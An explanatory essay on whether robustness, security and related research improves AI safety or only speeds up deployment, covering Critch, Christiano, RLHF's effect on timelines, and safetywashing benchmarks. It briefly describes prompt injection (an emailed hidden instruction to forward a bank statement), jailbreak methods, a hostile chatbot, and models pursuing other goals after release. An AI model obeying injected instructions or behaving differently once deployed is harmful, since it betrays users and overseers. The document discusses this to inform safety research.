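# How capability research areas such as robustness and security contribute to AI safety

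## What counts as capability research and what counts as safety research

Capability research in artificial intelligence (AI) is work whose main effect is to help AI systems do more, or do the same things more reliably or cheaply. Safety research is work meant to reduce the harm AI systems cause. A method for training a larger model on the same budget is clearly capability research, and a test of whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon is clearly safety research. Several fields fall between these cases. Companies pay for them because customers want dependable products, and many safety researchers also consider them part of their own field. Some researchers hold that nobody can make AI safe without progress in these fields. Others answer that industry will make this progress anyway, or that the progress brings dangerous systems sooner.

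### Six areas near the border

A robust system keeps behaving as intended when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by chance or because someone wants it to fail. Researchers mostly study accidental and deliberate changes separately, so robustness makes up two of the six areas.

Out-of-distribution generalisation deals with differences that arise by chance between a model's training data, the examples it learns from, and the situations where it is later used. Such a difference is called distribution shift. For example, a program that learned to read chest X-rays from one hospital's machine may misread images from another manufacturer's machine unless it generalises well.

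Adversarial robustness is a system's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. Spammers test a mail filter's robustness when they write "fr3e m0ney" to get past it. The usual attack on chatbots is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

Security covers everything else an attacker might target, including the files that store the model, the computers it runs on, and the accounts and tools it can use. For example, an assistant that sorts email may open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's latest bank statement, and follow it. This attack is called prompt injection, and it overlaps with adversarial robustness.

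In continual learning, a system acquires lasting knowledge or behaviour after release. Suppose a clerk corrects an AI office assistant in March about how the firm numbers its invoices. In June, the assistant should still number them correctly and still use the date format it knew in February. Neural networks tend to lose earlier knowledge when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

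Modularity means dividing a system into parts with limited, known connections. If a car's navigation unit keeps its map, route planner and voice as separate parts, an engineer can replace the voice without rechecking the routes.

Human-AI interaction concerns how people and AI systems inform, correct and rely on one another. For example, if a car's lane-keeping system switches off on the motorway, the driver needs to notice and have time to take the wheel.

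### Safety, existential safety and alignment

"Safety" covers more than one aim, and a research area can serve one without serving another. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) separates three terms that online discussions often treat as near-synonyms. AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size. Existential safety is the extreme special case of preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Critch calls this intent alignment, and uses "impact alignment" for the definition some writers prefer, which replaces "try" with "succeed".

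If a self-driving car's makers improve its braking in snow, fewer people die, so the work serves AI safety. It does nothing for existential safety, because a car has no way to threaten the species, however well it drives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) similarly argues that a future car that outdrives every human would carry a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it can only drive. The work improves alignment only on the "succeed" reading of alignment, since the car was already trying to stop before the improvement.

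Research can also help alignment without doing much for existential safety. Preference learning, the study of how machines can work out what people want, helps alignment, but Critch rates it as little use for existential safety because he expects companies to use it mainly to model consumers and sell to them. His larger worry is that alignment research usually concerns one system and one person, while the most serious dangers may come from many systems acting for many people.

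### Where to draw the border

To compare the ways of separating capability research from safety research, suppose a researcher publishes a new method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The method scores how far each input lies from the training data. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops and hands the case to a person. The method misses fewer unfamiliar inputs than older ones did and raises fewer false alarms.

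A natural way to separate capability research from safety research is by the property studied, though some work then counts as both. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated blog post written mainly for capability researchers, takes this approach. It defines capability work as enhancing and expanding what AI systems can do, including improving performance on existing tasks, and alignment work as ensuring that systems are safe, reliable and aligned with human values. A system that makes fewer mistakes on existing tasks both performs better and is more reliable, so the detector fits both definitions. So do several of the six areas, and the post lists adversarial robustness and security among the topics where the two kinds of work overlap.

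Classifying research by its effect on the world doesn't give a more consistent answer. The detector prevents accidents when it is part of a monitor that halts an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) in unfamiliar surroundings. A drone maker might use it to fly drones in places previously considered too risky. A developer might collect the flagged inputs and train on them to produce a more capable model. All of this could happen within a year of publication, and the researcher has no control over it.

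Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems, and that the terms cause problems when applied to research. Calling a system generally capable is informative because performance on many tasks now tends to improve together, and what goals the system has is a separate question. But one research technique often affects both properties. For example, training language models on people's ratings of their answers made the models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since those who think alignment is very hard tend to see most existing work as useless or harmful. In Ngo's view, most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to carry over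 to others. He calls this applications research, a category that would presumably include work on better braking in snow.

Ngo proposes classifying research by two features of the work itself rather than by its effects. The first is a focus on the worst case, meaning rare and serious misbehaviour, whereas most research tries to improve average performance. He compares this with cybersecurity, where ideally all software engineering would produce secure software, but in practice highly secure systems seldom get built unless security is some team's main priority. The second is an interest in how a system works internally, as opposed to its outward behaviour or simply getting it to work. Alignment research is mostly work with both features, and capability research is mostly work with neither, the standard example being the training of ever larger models, though there is a spectrum between them.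 Adversarial robustness is hard to place because it focuses on the worst case, but its best defences so far are fairly makeshift engineering.

On this scheme, the detector's place depends on how the researcher built it. A method tuned to do well on average over a standard set of test images sits near the capability end. One designed to hold up when an attacker disguises a strange input as an ordinary one is closer to the alignment end, and closer still if the paper explains what inside the network makes an input register as strange. A reader can check all of this from the paper, which is better than guessing at effects, but the scheme can't show whether the detector will reduce harm. Ngo also grants that his placement of each subfield on the grid is subjective.

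One reviewer of Ngo's post wanted to replace "average-case versus worst-case" with "fragile versus robust". Fragile methods are enough when people can tolerate a failure and repair the system afterwards, but robust methods are needed when even one failure would be intolerable. The reviewer also asked for a measure of how much research clarifies the human side, since people are often confused about what they want. This addition matters for human-AI interaction, which has no obvious place on the original grid.

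Another reader preferred to classify research by intention, so that work aimed primarily at making AI aligned is alignment research and work aimed primarily at making it more capable is capability research. Under this rule the same detector, with identical formulas, is safety research if its author fears accidents with AI agents and capability research if she wants warehouse robots to be more productive. Ngo objected that one could read everything a scientist had published and still not know which kind of research it was, and that grants would go to people who profess the right motives. The reader answered that motives are easier to judge than distant consequences, because people usually state them, and that the rule was meant to advise researchers on what to do with their time. The rule makes sense as career advice, but it cannot classify a paper by its content, and the reader agreed that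 funders should judge a proposal by whether the research looks useful.

None of these rules cleanly separates capability research from safety research. If capability research is defined by its main effect and safety research by its aim, a single paper can be both.

### How current agendas place the six areas

The Singapore Consensus, written by Bengio and colleagues after a May 2026 meeting with more than 100 participants, limits itself to research on "making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", so it classifies research by the property being improved. It defines robustness to cover both unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. It gives adversarial robustness its own heading under building systems, and lists anomaly detectors, which are similar to the detector above, among the tools for monitoring a system in use. Modularity gets much less space, as one possible way to make systems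 "safe by design" by assembling them from smaller verified components. A companion report on AI agents includes human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent among its ten principles. It makes prompt injection a priority for agents in the economy, and acknowledges that progress on reliability and security is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". It also warns against safetywashing, which is using safety to justify work that doesn't improve safety on balance.

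*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the same topics in terms of risks and safeguards. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, mentions threats to human autonomy among the report's systemic risks, which include part of human-AI interaction as a source of harm. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes how developers combine several safeguards by training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking its use after release.

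The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to treating robustness as part of alignment. *Learning Theory*, one of the research areas in its Alignment Project, starts from the observation that training data determine a model's behaviour only on the inputs they contain, while infinitely many different behaviours on other inputs would fit the same data. A model may therefore act as intended in training and pursue something else after release. UK AISI lists distribution shift and worst-case adversarial prompts among the ways alignment can fail, alongside badly specified rewards and failures of human oversight. It also treats continual learning as a hazard, and asks how quickly models forget their safety constraints under repeated further training and whether anyone can prove a limit on the rate. It knows of no earlier work on that question.

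### Needed, enough, or helpful at the margin

UK AISI and Critch could both be right about robustness, because they are assessing different things. UK AISI is making a claim about what safety requires when it calls robustness guarantees "our only line of defence once a model operates in open environments". Critch is scoring how much further contributions to the field would help existential safety, and he gives out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10 on a scale he describes as entirely subjective.

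A research area is necessary for safety if no system can be safe without the property it studies, and sufficient if that property alone makes a system safe. It is helpful at the margin if one more researcher or grant would make harm less likely, given the work already under way. For example, brakes are necessary for a safe car but not sufficient, because a car with perfect brakes can still steer into a wall. Even though brakes are necessary, another year of publicly funded brake research might achieve nothing if manufacturers were about to do the same work themselves.

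Critch considers an AI operation that will happen a million times and must never end in disaster. To be even 55% sure that every run will be safe, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each, since 0.9999994 to the power of a million is roughly 0.55. If the first thousand runs went well in a controlled setting and the setting is changing, whether the rest will be safe is, Critch writes, a special case of the out-of-distribution problem. He accepts that existential safety involves such questions, but he gives the field a low score for how much an extra contribution would help, chiefly because he expects progress in it to speed up the release of products. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply on Critch's post, thought that this assessment skipped the central issue. He wrote that the goal of the field is basically to make sure a system keeps a property that developers can test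 only during training, and that many people believe much of the expected harm from AI will come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad had they seen it in training. If they are right, the need for this research is large, but how much an extra contribution would help is still a separate question.

Hardly anyone claims that any one of the six areas is enough. The 2025 edition of the agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues), describes technical solutions as a whole as necessary but not sufficient for AI safety. With the same caution, developers layer safeguards to limit the damage when any single one fails, according to the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

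Four questions keep these claims apart when applied to a particular area:

1. What fails without it? This tests need. Without some way of noticing unfamiliar inputs, a system answers a question far outside its training as readily as any other, and nobody knows to step in.
2. Would it come anyway? Critch thinks robustness to changing environments was never especially neglected and never will be, because technology companies cannot sell AI products without it. The less an area pays, the more an outside contribution can add.
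3. What harm could it do? Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, put this to 29 research directions. They attached possible negative side effects to every one and guaranteed the benefit of none. A detector that lets drones fly in new places will also let armed drones fly there.
4. What does it leave unsolved? A detector of unfamiliar inputs has no bearing on what a system does with familiar ones. If the system pursues a bad goal under perfectly ordinary conditions, the detector will never go off.

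## Whether better reliability makes deployed AI safer or only brings it sooner

If companies are going to make AI reliable anyway, outside research on reliability may change nothing except the date on which products come out. Critch argues this about out-of-distribution robustness, and the argument applies just as well to any property that customers pay for. It has three steps:

1. Companies will pay for research on reliability themselves, because they can't sell AI products without it.
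2. A company releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level.
3. Extra research gets the product to that level sooner, so it is no more reliable on the day of release than it would have been.

Critch's scores reflect this reasoning. He gave out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, compared with 8 for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He rated the neglect of out-of-distribution robustness at 3 out of 10 in 2020, down from 5 in 2015, and predicted 1 for 2030. He considers a topic neglected when its technical progress falls short of what is needed, even if the topic is fashionable.

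Critch also complained that researchers in the field seldom think about how society works and so can't see the consequences of the technology they help build. Christiano found this plausible, but he asked which consequences Critch had in mind, and whether the complaint was an argument against progress in the field or only against spending time with the people in it.

Critch thinks contributions to the field have little direct value for humanity's long-term future, but he doesn't want people to fear it for speeding up AI. He recommends it to students as moderately educational. Anyone who argues that the research does harm would also have to show that, without it, people would have used the extra time before release to make AI safer.

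Companies will pay for reliability, but paying for it doesn't guarantee that they get it. In a series of posts on AI safety written with others, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks gave the example of Tesla, which was using petabytes of data from its own task to improve robustness and still hadn't solved the problem. Critch also made a partial exception for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, because researchers there had somewhat neglected robustness. Still, a hard problem that rich companies are already working on isn't an obvious choice for another grant. The part of the argument that most needs defending is the assumption that companies deploy AI once it reaches a fixed level of reliability.

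### Two release rules

Christiano doubted that companies wait for a fixed level of reliability. He thought it more plausible that they weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a product when its reliability and speed add up to some total. To compare the two rules, suppose a product scores 4 for reliability and 4 for speed today, and both scores rise by 1 a year. A research group then publishes a method that immediately adds 2 points of reliability.

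| The company releases when | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| reliability reaches 6 | year 2: reliability 6, speed 6 | now: reliability 6, speed 4 |
| reliability plus speed reaches 10 | year 1: reliability 5, speed 5 | now: reliability 6, speed 4 |

Under the fixed-level rule, the research brings the product out two years sooner. The product is no more reliable, and it is slower because the company had two fewer years to work on speed. Under the combined-total rule, the product comes out one year sooner, with reliability 6 instead of 5. The research leads to the same product under both rules, and only what people would have got without the research differs, so inspecting the product can't show which rule applies.

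Critch confirmed that he had more or less assumed a fixed level of reliability. He thinks reliability dominates decisions about releasing real-world technology, so treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. His argument doesn't need a strict cut-off. Suppose the company uses a weighted average, with a weight of *w* on reliability and 1 − *w* on speed. The research brings release forward by 2*w* years and adds 2(1 − *w*) points to reliability at release, provided release was at least that far off. With 90% of the weight on reliability, the product comes out 1.8 years sooner and only 0.2 points more reliable, which is close to what Critch expects.

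Reliability research helps more under Christiano's rule if other qualities are improving quickly. If speed rises by 3 points a year instead of 1, the total reaches 10 after six months without the research, when reliability is only 4.5. With the research, the company releases immediately at reliability 6, so the public gets a product that is 1.5 points more reliable, six months sooner. If the company instead releases at a fixed level of reliability, faster progress on speed makes no difference, and the research still brings release forward by two years.

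### Evidence that could separate the rules

Neither Critch nor Christiano offered data, and Christiano thought much of their disagreement came from different estimates of how large various risks are. A useful test would be a reliability method available to only some developers. If companies release products at a fixed level of reliability, developers with the method should release sooner, with the same failure rate at release as other developers. If companies weigh reliability against other qualities, products made with the method should also fail less often at release. One could also compare products that do the same job. Their failure rates at release should be similar if companies use a fixed level, but companies that trade one quality for another should sometimes release a fast or cheap product that fails more often.

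Both tests would be hard to run on AI. New systems are used for harder tasks, so failure rates from different years aren't comparable. Customers may also become stricter, in which case reliability at release would rise even if every company released its system as soon as customers would accept it.

The release delays and training pauses of 2026 don't settle the question either. A company will hold back an unreliable product under both rules, since a low enough reliability score also keeps the total down. A delay would be evidence for Critch's view if the product were ahead of its rivals in every other respect and the company released it as soon as failures fell to a set rate. Training pauses are even weaker evidence, because a company may stop training out of concern for what a system could do inside the company's own computers, which neither rule covers.

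Research may also help raise the required level of reliability. Critch thinks technical research helps existential safety mainly by preparing for demands that governments and the public will later make of AI companies. If the technique for meeting a demand is ten years of research away rather than one, companies can more easily claim that nobody could meet it. He doesn't apply this argument to out-of-distribution robustness, but it seems to fit. Suppose that, after the new method appears, a regulator sees that higher reliability is feasible and raises the required level from 6 to 8. The company then releases in year 2, as it would have without the research, but with reliability 8 instead of 6.

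Koen Holtman, who used to work for a maker of medical equipment, replied to Critch that stricter oversight needn't wait for research. A medical regulator can already keep a diagnostic AI product off the market if the maker hasn't documented and checked its development well enough, and he saw no technical obstacle to treating other powerful AI systems the same way. He thought stricter requirements depend more on politics than on new methods.

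### When the harm falls on someone else

The threshold argument assumes that the customer is the one harmed when a product fails, but often someone else is. Suppose a company sells delivery robots to shops. For $3 million, it could develop better obstacle detection that would save the shops $1 million in damaged goods and save pedestrians $9 million in injuries. The shops will pay at most $1 million extra for this, so the company doesn't develop it, even though it would save $10 million in all. If a university did the work instead, it would give pedestrians protection that the market had not provided.

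Courts and regulators can restore a company's commercial incentive to prevent injuries by making it pay for them. They can't do so after a catastrophe that destroys the company or the courts. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so the larger a possible disaster is, the smaller the share of the damage the company has a commercial reason to prevent.

Not all reliability research protects bystanders. A method that only stops robots from dropping parcels will lead shops to buy more robots, so pedestrians will encounter more of them. Even research that makes a system less dangerous to everyone can leave the public worse off if it leads to the system's release. Suppose a system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its developer refuses to release anything above 3%. Research that cuts the chance to 2% allows the release, which exposes the public to a risk they would otherwise have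 avoided. If the developer would have released the system at 4% anyway, the same research halves the risk. The market's neglect of bystanders therefore strengthens the case for research that protects them, but whether that research makes the public safer also depends on how much risk developers will accept.

### Side effects on general capability

Critch's argument is about when products come out. A related worry is that safety research also advances general capability, a side effect called a capabilities externality. Hendrycks considers this side effect for each research area he discusses, and he also asks to what extent progress in general capability would help solve the area's problem. If more capable models will solve the problem anyway, separate work on it adds little. He wants differential progress, which means improving a safety property relative to general capability.

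Researchers can sometimes improve safety without advancing general capabilities by narrowing the goal. Truthful AI, for example, usually combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, because a model that is right about more things is more useful for almost any task. Honesty in Hendrycks's sense only requires a model to output what it holds to be true, so researchers can work on it without teaching the model new facts. They can also work on robustness separately from general accuracy, since a model can become more accurate on familiar data without becoming much more robust. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how safety benchmarks relate to general capabilities in *Safetywashing*.

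Hendrycks wants capabilities externalities to be minimal in any area where many people work. But a small externality may be worth accepting. Suppose one project yields 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability, and another yields 1 unit of safety and no capability. Someone minimizing externalities would pick the second. If a unit of capability does as much harm as *X* units of safety do good, the first project is worth 10 − *X* and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever *X* is below 9. Defenders of the strict rule reply that researchers under commercial pressure will convince themselves that *X* is low, which is a reasonable worry but doesn't establish the actual value of *X*.

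Critch's objection can apply even to a project with no capabilities externality. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might leave a model's knowledge and reasoning unchanged, but a hospital might still buy the model because of the detector. Supporters of minimal externalities accept that safer systems are more likely to reach the market, but they consider this effect small compared with that of research aimed directly at capability. Critch claims that making systems more likely to reach the market is the main effect of robustness research.

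### The dispute over human feedback

Much of this argument has been about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that get high predicted ratings. Christiano worked on the technique at the AI company OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Before then, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted a basic version working so that researchers could study how it fails, for instance by producing answers that look good to raters but aren't.

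In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) judged that early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had been worthwhile. The same ingredients appear in several more ambitious alignment proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He didn't think RLHF mattered much to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and he expected that others would have developed it anyway as it came to matter more. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt change once they realized what it could do. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

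Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought this estimate was far too low. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3, the company's earlier language model. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

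Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI designing it for conversation and making it free to the public, at a time when most people hadn't noticed how good language models had already become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 was released, so it made more sense to ask how much earlier investment came because of ChatGPT.

Part of the disagreement between Habryka and Christiano disappeared when they compared definitions. Habryka was counting roughly $200 billion to $500 billion of total AI investment in 2023, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano readily accepted that. Christiano estimated that OpenAI would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks if it had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought this money would go more directly towards highly general AI than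 most investment does. Both estimates are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and only part of that effect is due to RLHF.

A few weeks later, Microsoft's new chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to provide a natural experiment. It was hostile to some users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF had made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly. For example, it repeated itself a great deal, which older models trained without RLHF hadn't done. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because outsiders were guessing how it was trained.

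One participant in the discussion suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide on releases largely by whether they can prevent the bad ones. If so, Critch is close to right about chatbots. But Christiano pointed out in a separate discussion that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before ChatGPT and had kept it for research, without publicity. A company can hold back a system that is reliable enough to sell, so the effect of reliability research on release dates also depends on companies' choices. Christiano thought critics should object to laboratories deliberately creating hype to help themselves, not to research that makes products workable.

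### Safety measures that let AI climb higher

Critch objects that safety work may bring AI sooner without making it safer. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025) that such work may also make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong because she may then die instead of breaking a few bones.

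Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure will occur, where failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. The third is that safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be at that point. The fourth is that nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

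Whether a safety measure that delays failure reduces expected damage depends on how likely failure remains. Suppose AI gains one unit of power a year, and a failure does damage equal to the square of the AI's power. Without the measure, AI first fails in year 3 and does 9 units of damage. With it, AI first fails in year 6 and does 36. But if the measure also cuts the chance that AI ever fails to 20%, the expected damage is 7.2, and the measure is worth having. The measure breaks even when that chance is 25%.

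Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons against Optimism, their name for the hope of avoiding failure. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, such as programmers, regulators and off switches, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also gets harder and harder to achieve, while doing damage takes no precision. Finally, if people use AI itself to build the safeguards, the balance between protection and danger will fluctuate, and a lapse will do more harm the later it comes.

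These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but in the example a 24% chance of failure was good enough. The philosophers answer that the possible damage may have no upper limit, in which case safety has to come ever closer to perfection. They accept that if there is a maximum, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to do that much damage. So someone who thinks AI is already that powerful, or soon will be, has little reason to withhold safety measures on these grounds.

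A second reply, Mitigation, is to reduce the damage a failure does, as a net would for a falling climber. The philosophers do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they warn that mitigation can also change when failures happen. If power grows by one unit a year and damage is the square of power, a certain failure in year 3 does 9 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 5 does 13 on average. They accept that some measures both prevent failures and reduce the damage. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely, and the climber can grab one on the way down, so they may be a good idea even if she climbs higher. The philosophers think adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail, and resistance to prompt injection similarly combine the two effects.

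Holism, their third family of replies, covers effects beyond the first failure. People might learn from a serious accident, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. The catastrophe may also be unavoidable, in which case there is every reason to prevent smaller disasters before it. The philosophers answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on the next, and that nobody can be confident that the benefits will outweigh the catastrophe. They find the case of an unavoidable catastrophe more complicated, because preventing smaller disasters might attract more funding to AI and so make the catastrophe happen sooner. They don't claim to know the net effect.

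When a link to *AI Safety* appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that the central safety measure people are asking for is a pause in AI development. A pause would stop AI from becoming more powerful, so the premise that safety measures make AI more powerful at its first failure doesn't apply to a pause. Cappelen and colleagues don't list a pause among the replies they consider, though they mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a policy that might follow from their argument.

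## Measuring whether a research area improves safety beyond general capability

To identify differential progress, researchers have to separate out the part of a safety gain that comes from greater capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues proposed doing this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They checked whether models that scored higher on capability benchmarks also scored higher on safety benchmarks.

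### From a table of scores to a correlation

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which are language models that developers have trained further to respond to users, and 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A ten-point lead may be huge on one benchmark and trivial on another, so they standardised each column. If *x*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s raw score on benchmark *j*, its standardised score is

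*z*ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢⱼ − average of column *j*) ÷ (standard deviation of column *j*)

The standard deviation measures how widely the models' scores are spread. A standardised score of 1 means that a model scored one standard deviation above the average on that benchmark.

The next step turns each row into a single number. Principal component analysis finds a weight *w*ⱼ for each benchmark, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted sums differ as much as possible from model to model. These weights make up the first principal component, and model *i*'s capability score is

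*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ

With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights would be about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. In the actual data, scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest model to 4.85 for the best.

The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the table. This is about what we would expect, because the average correlation *r* between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5%. If all 12 benchmarks correlated equally, the share would be (1 + 11*r*) ÷ 12, or about 70%. One number therefore summarises the models' capabilities fairly well, though it leaves out more than a quarter of the variance.

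Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. If *m* is the number of models, *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and no models tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² ÷ (*m*(*m*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here are five imaginary models on two safety tests, with 5 as the best rank:

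| Capability rank | Safety rank on test A | Safety rank on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

On test A, the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, and more capable models are mostly safer. On test B, they add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, and more capable models tend to do slightly worse.

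Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages and call anything below 40% low. For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The 40% threshold is a convention, and 26 models are too few to place a benchmark very precisely above or below it. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to 70%. They aren't independent, since eight of them are different sizes of one model, Qwen-1.5.

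### What the test showed about robustness

Robustness benchmarks fell into two groups. For the image tests, the measure of capability was accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | language questions with typos, paraphrases and other disguises | 65.5% |
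| ImageNet-A | natural photographs that an older image model got wrong | 97.9% |
| Human jailbreaks | prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| TAP | jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
| GCG | harmful requests followed by a computed string of text | −28.4% |
| PGD | images with tiny changes computed to cause errors | −41.8% |

The high correlations make sense given how researchers built the first three benchmarks. The attacks in AdvGLUE targeted older models, and newer models seem to handle the altered questions much like any others. Scores on the ordinary questions behind AdvGLUE and a successor had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so the attacks did little to make AdvGLUE a separate test.

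Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests are more likely to track capability than attacks generated for the model under test. This fits the image results, but the jailbreaks in the table were also developed on other models and then reused. Another explanation is that the tests are scored differently. A model has to answer correctly to do well on ANLI, but on a jailbreak test it only has to avoid producing the harmful answer, and a weak model may not know how to produce one.

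The −41.8% correlation for PGD partly reflects how each model was defended, and doesn't show that larger models are easier to attack. Most of the models in that comparison came from four network designs, which researchers had trained against attacks of many strengths. Training against stronger attacks usually makes an image model more resistant but less accurate on ordinary images, which makes the correlation more negative.

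About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely tied to capability. A developer could safetywash by training a larger model, getting a higher score on one of these benchmarks and advertising the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues think safetywashing also happens when people assume that anything from a well-known safety team is safety research, or when applicants describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

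BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, shows how a capability result can be reported as a safety result without anyone hiding anything. In its main questions, a passage describes two people and the model has to recognise that it doesn't have enough information to say, for example, which of them is strong. A second set supplies the missing information, so a model can answer by reading carefully. This set was included only for comparison, and its correlation with capability is 76.8%, against −37.3% for the main questions. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on it as a safety measure. The problem has continued with models released since 2024. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, and that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias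 result in recent commercial releases.

### The choice of metric can decide the answer

A property can look like general capability or like something separate, depending on how it is measured. One example is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct.

One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Another, the root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, compares each level of confidence with the share of answers at that level that were right, then squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Lower scores are better on both measures.

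Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% confident. Model B is right 90% of the time and always says it is certain. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident, but B has the better Brier score:

| | Right answers | Stated confidence | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

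The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together. If *c* is a level of confidence and *p* is the share of answers at that level that are right, then

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, regardless of the model's confidence. For B, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.09, so most of its score is unrelated to calibration.

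On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between chat models' accuracy and their Brier scores, but only 20.1% between accuracy and RMS calibration error. (They reversed both scores so that higher meant better.) For image models, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. They recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models, which seems right, but its correlation with accuracy isn't always low. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, it was 47.9%, above their 40% cutoff for a low correlation. It fell to −7.0% after they adjusted each model's confidence with a single scaling factor.

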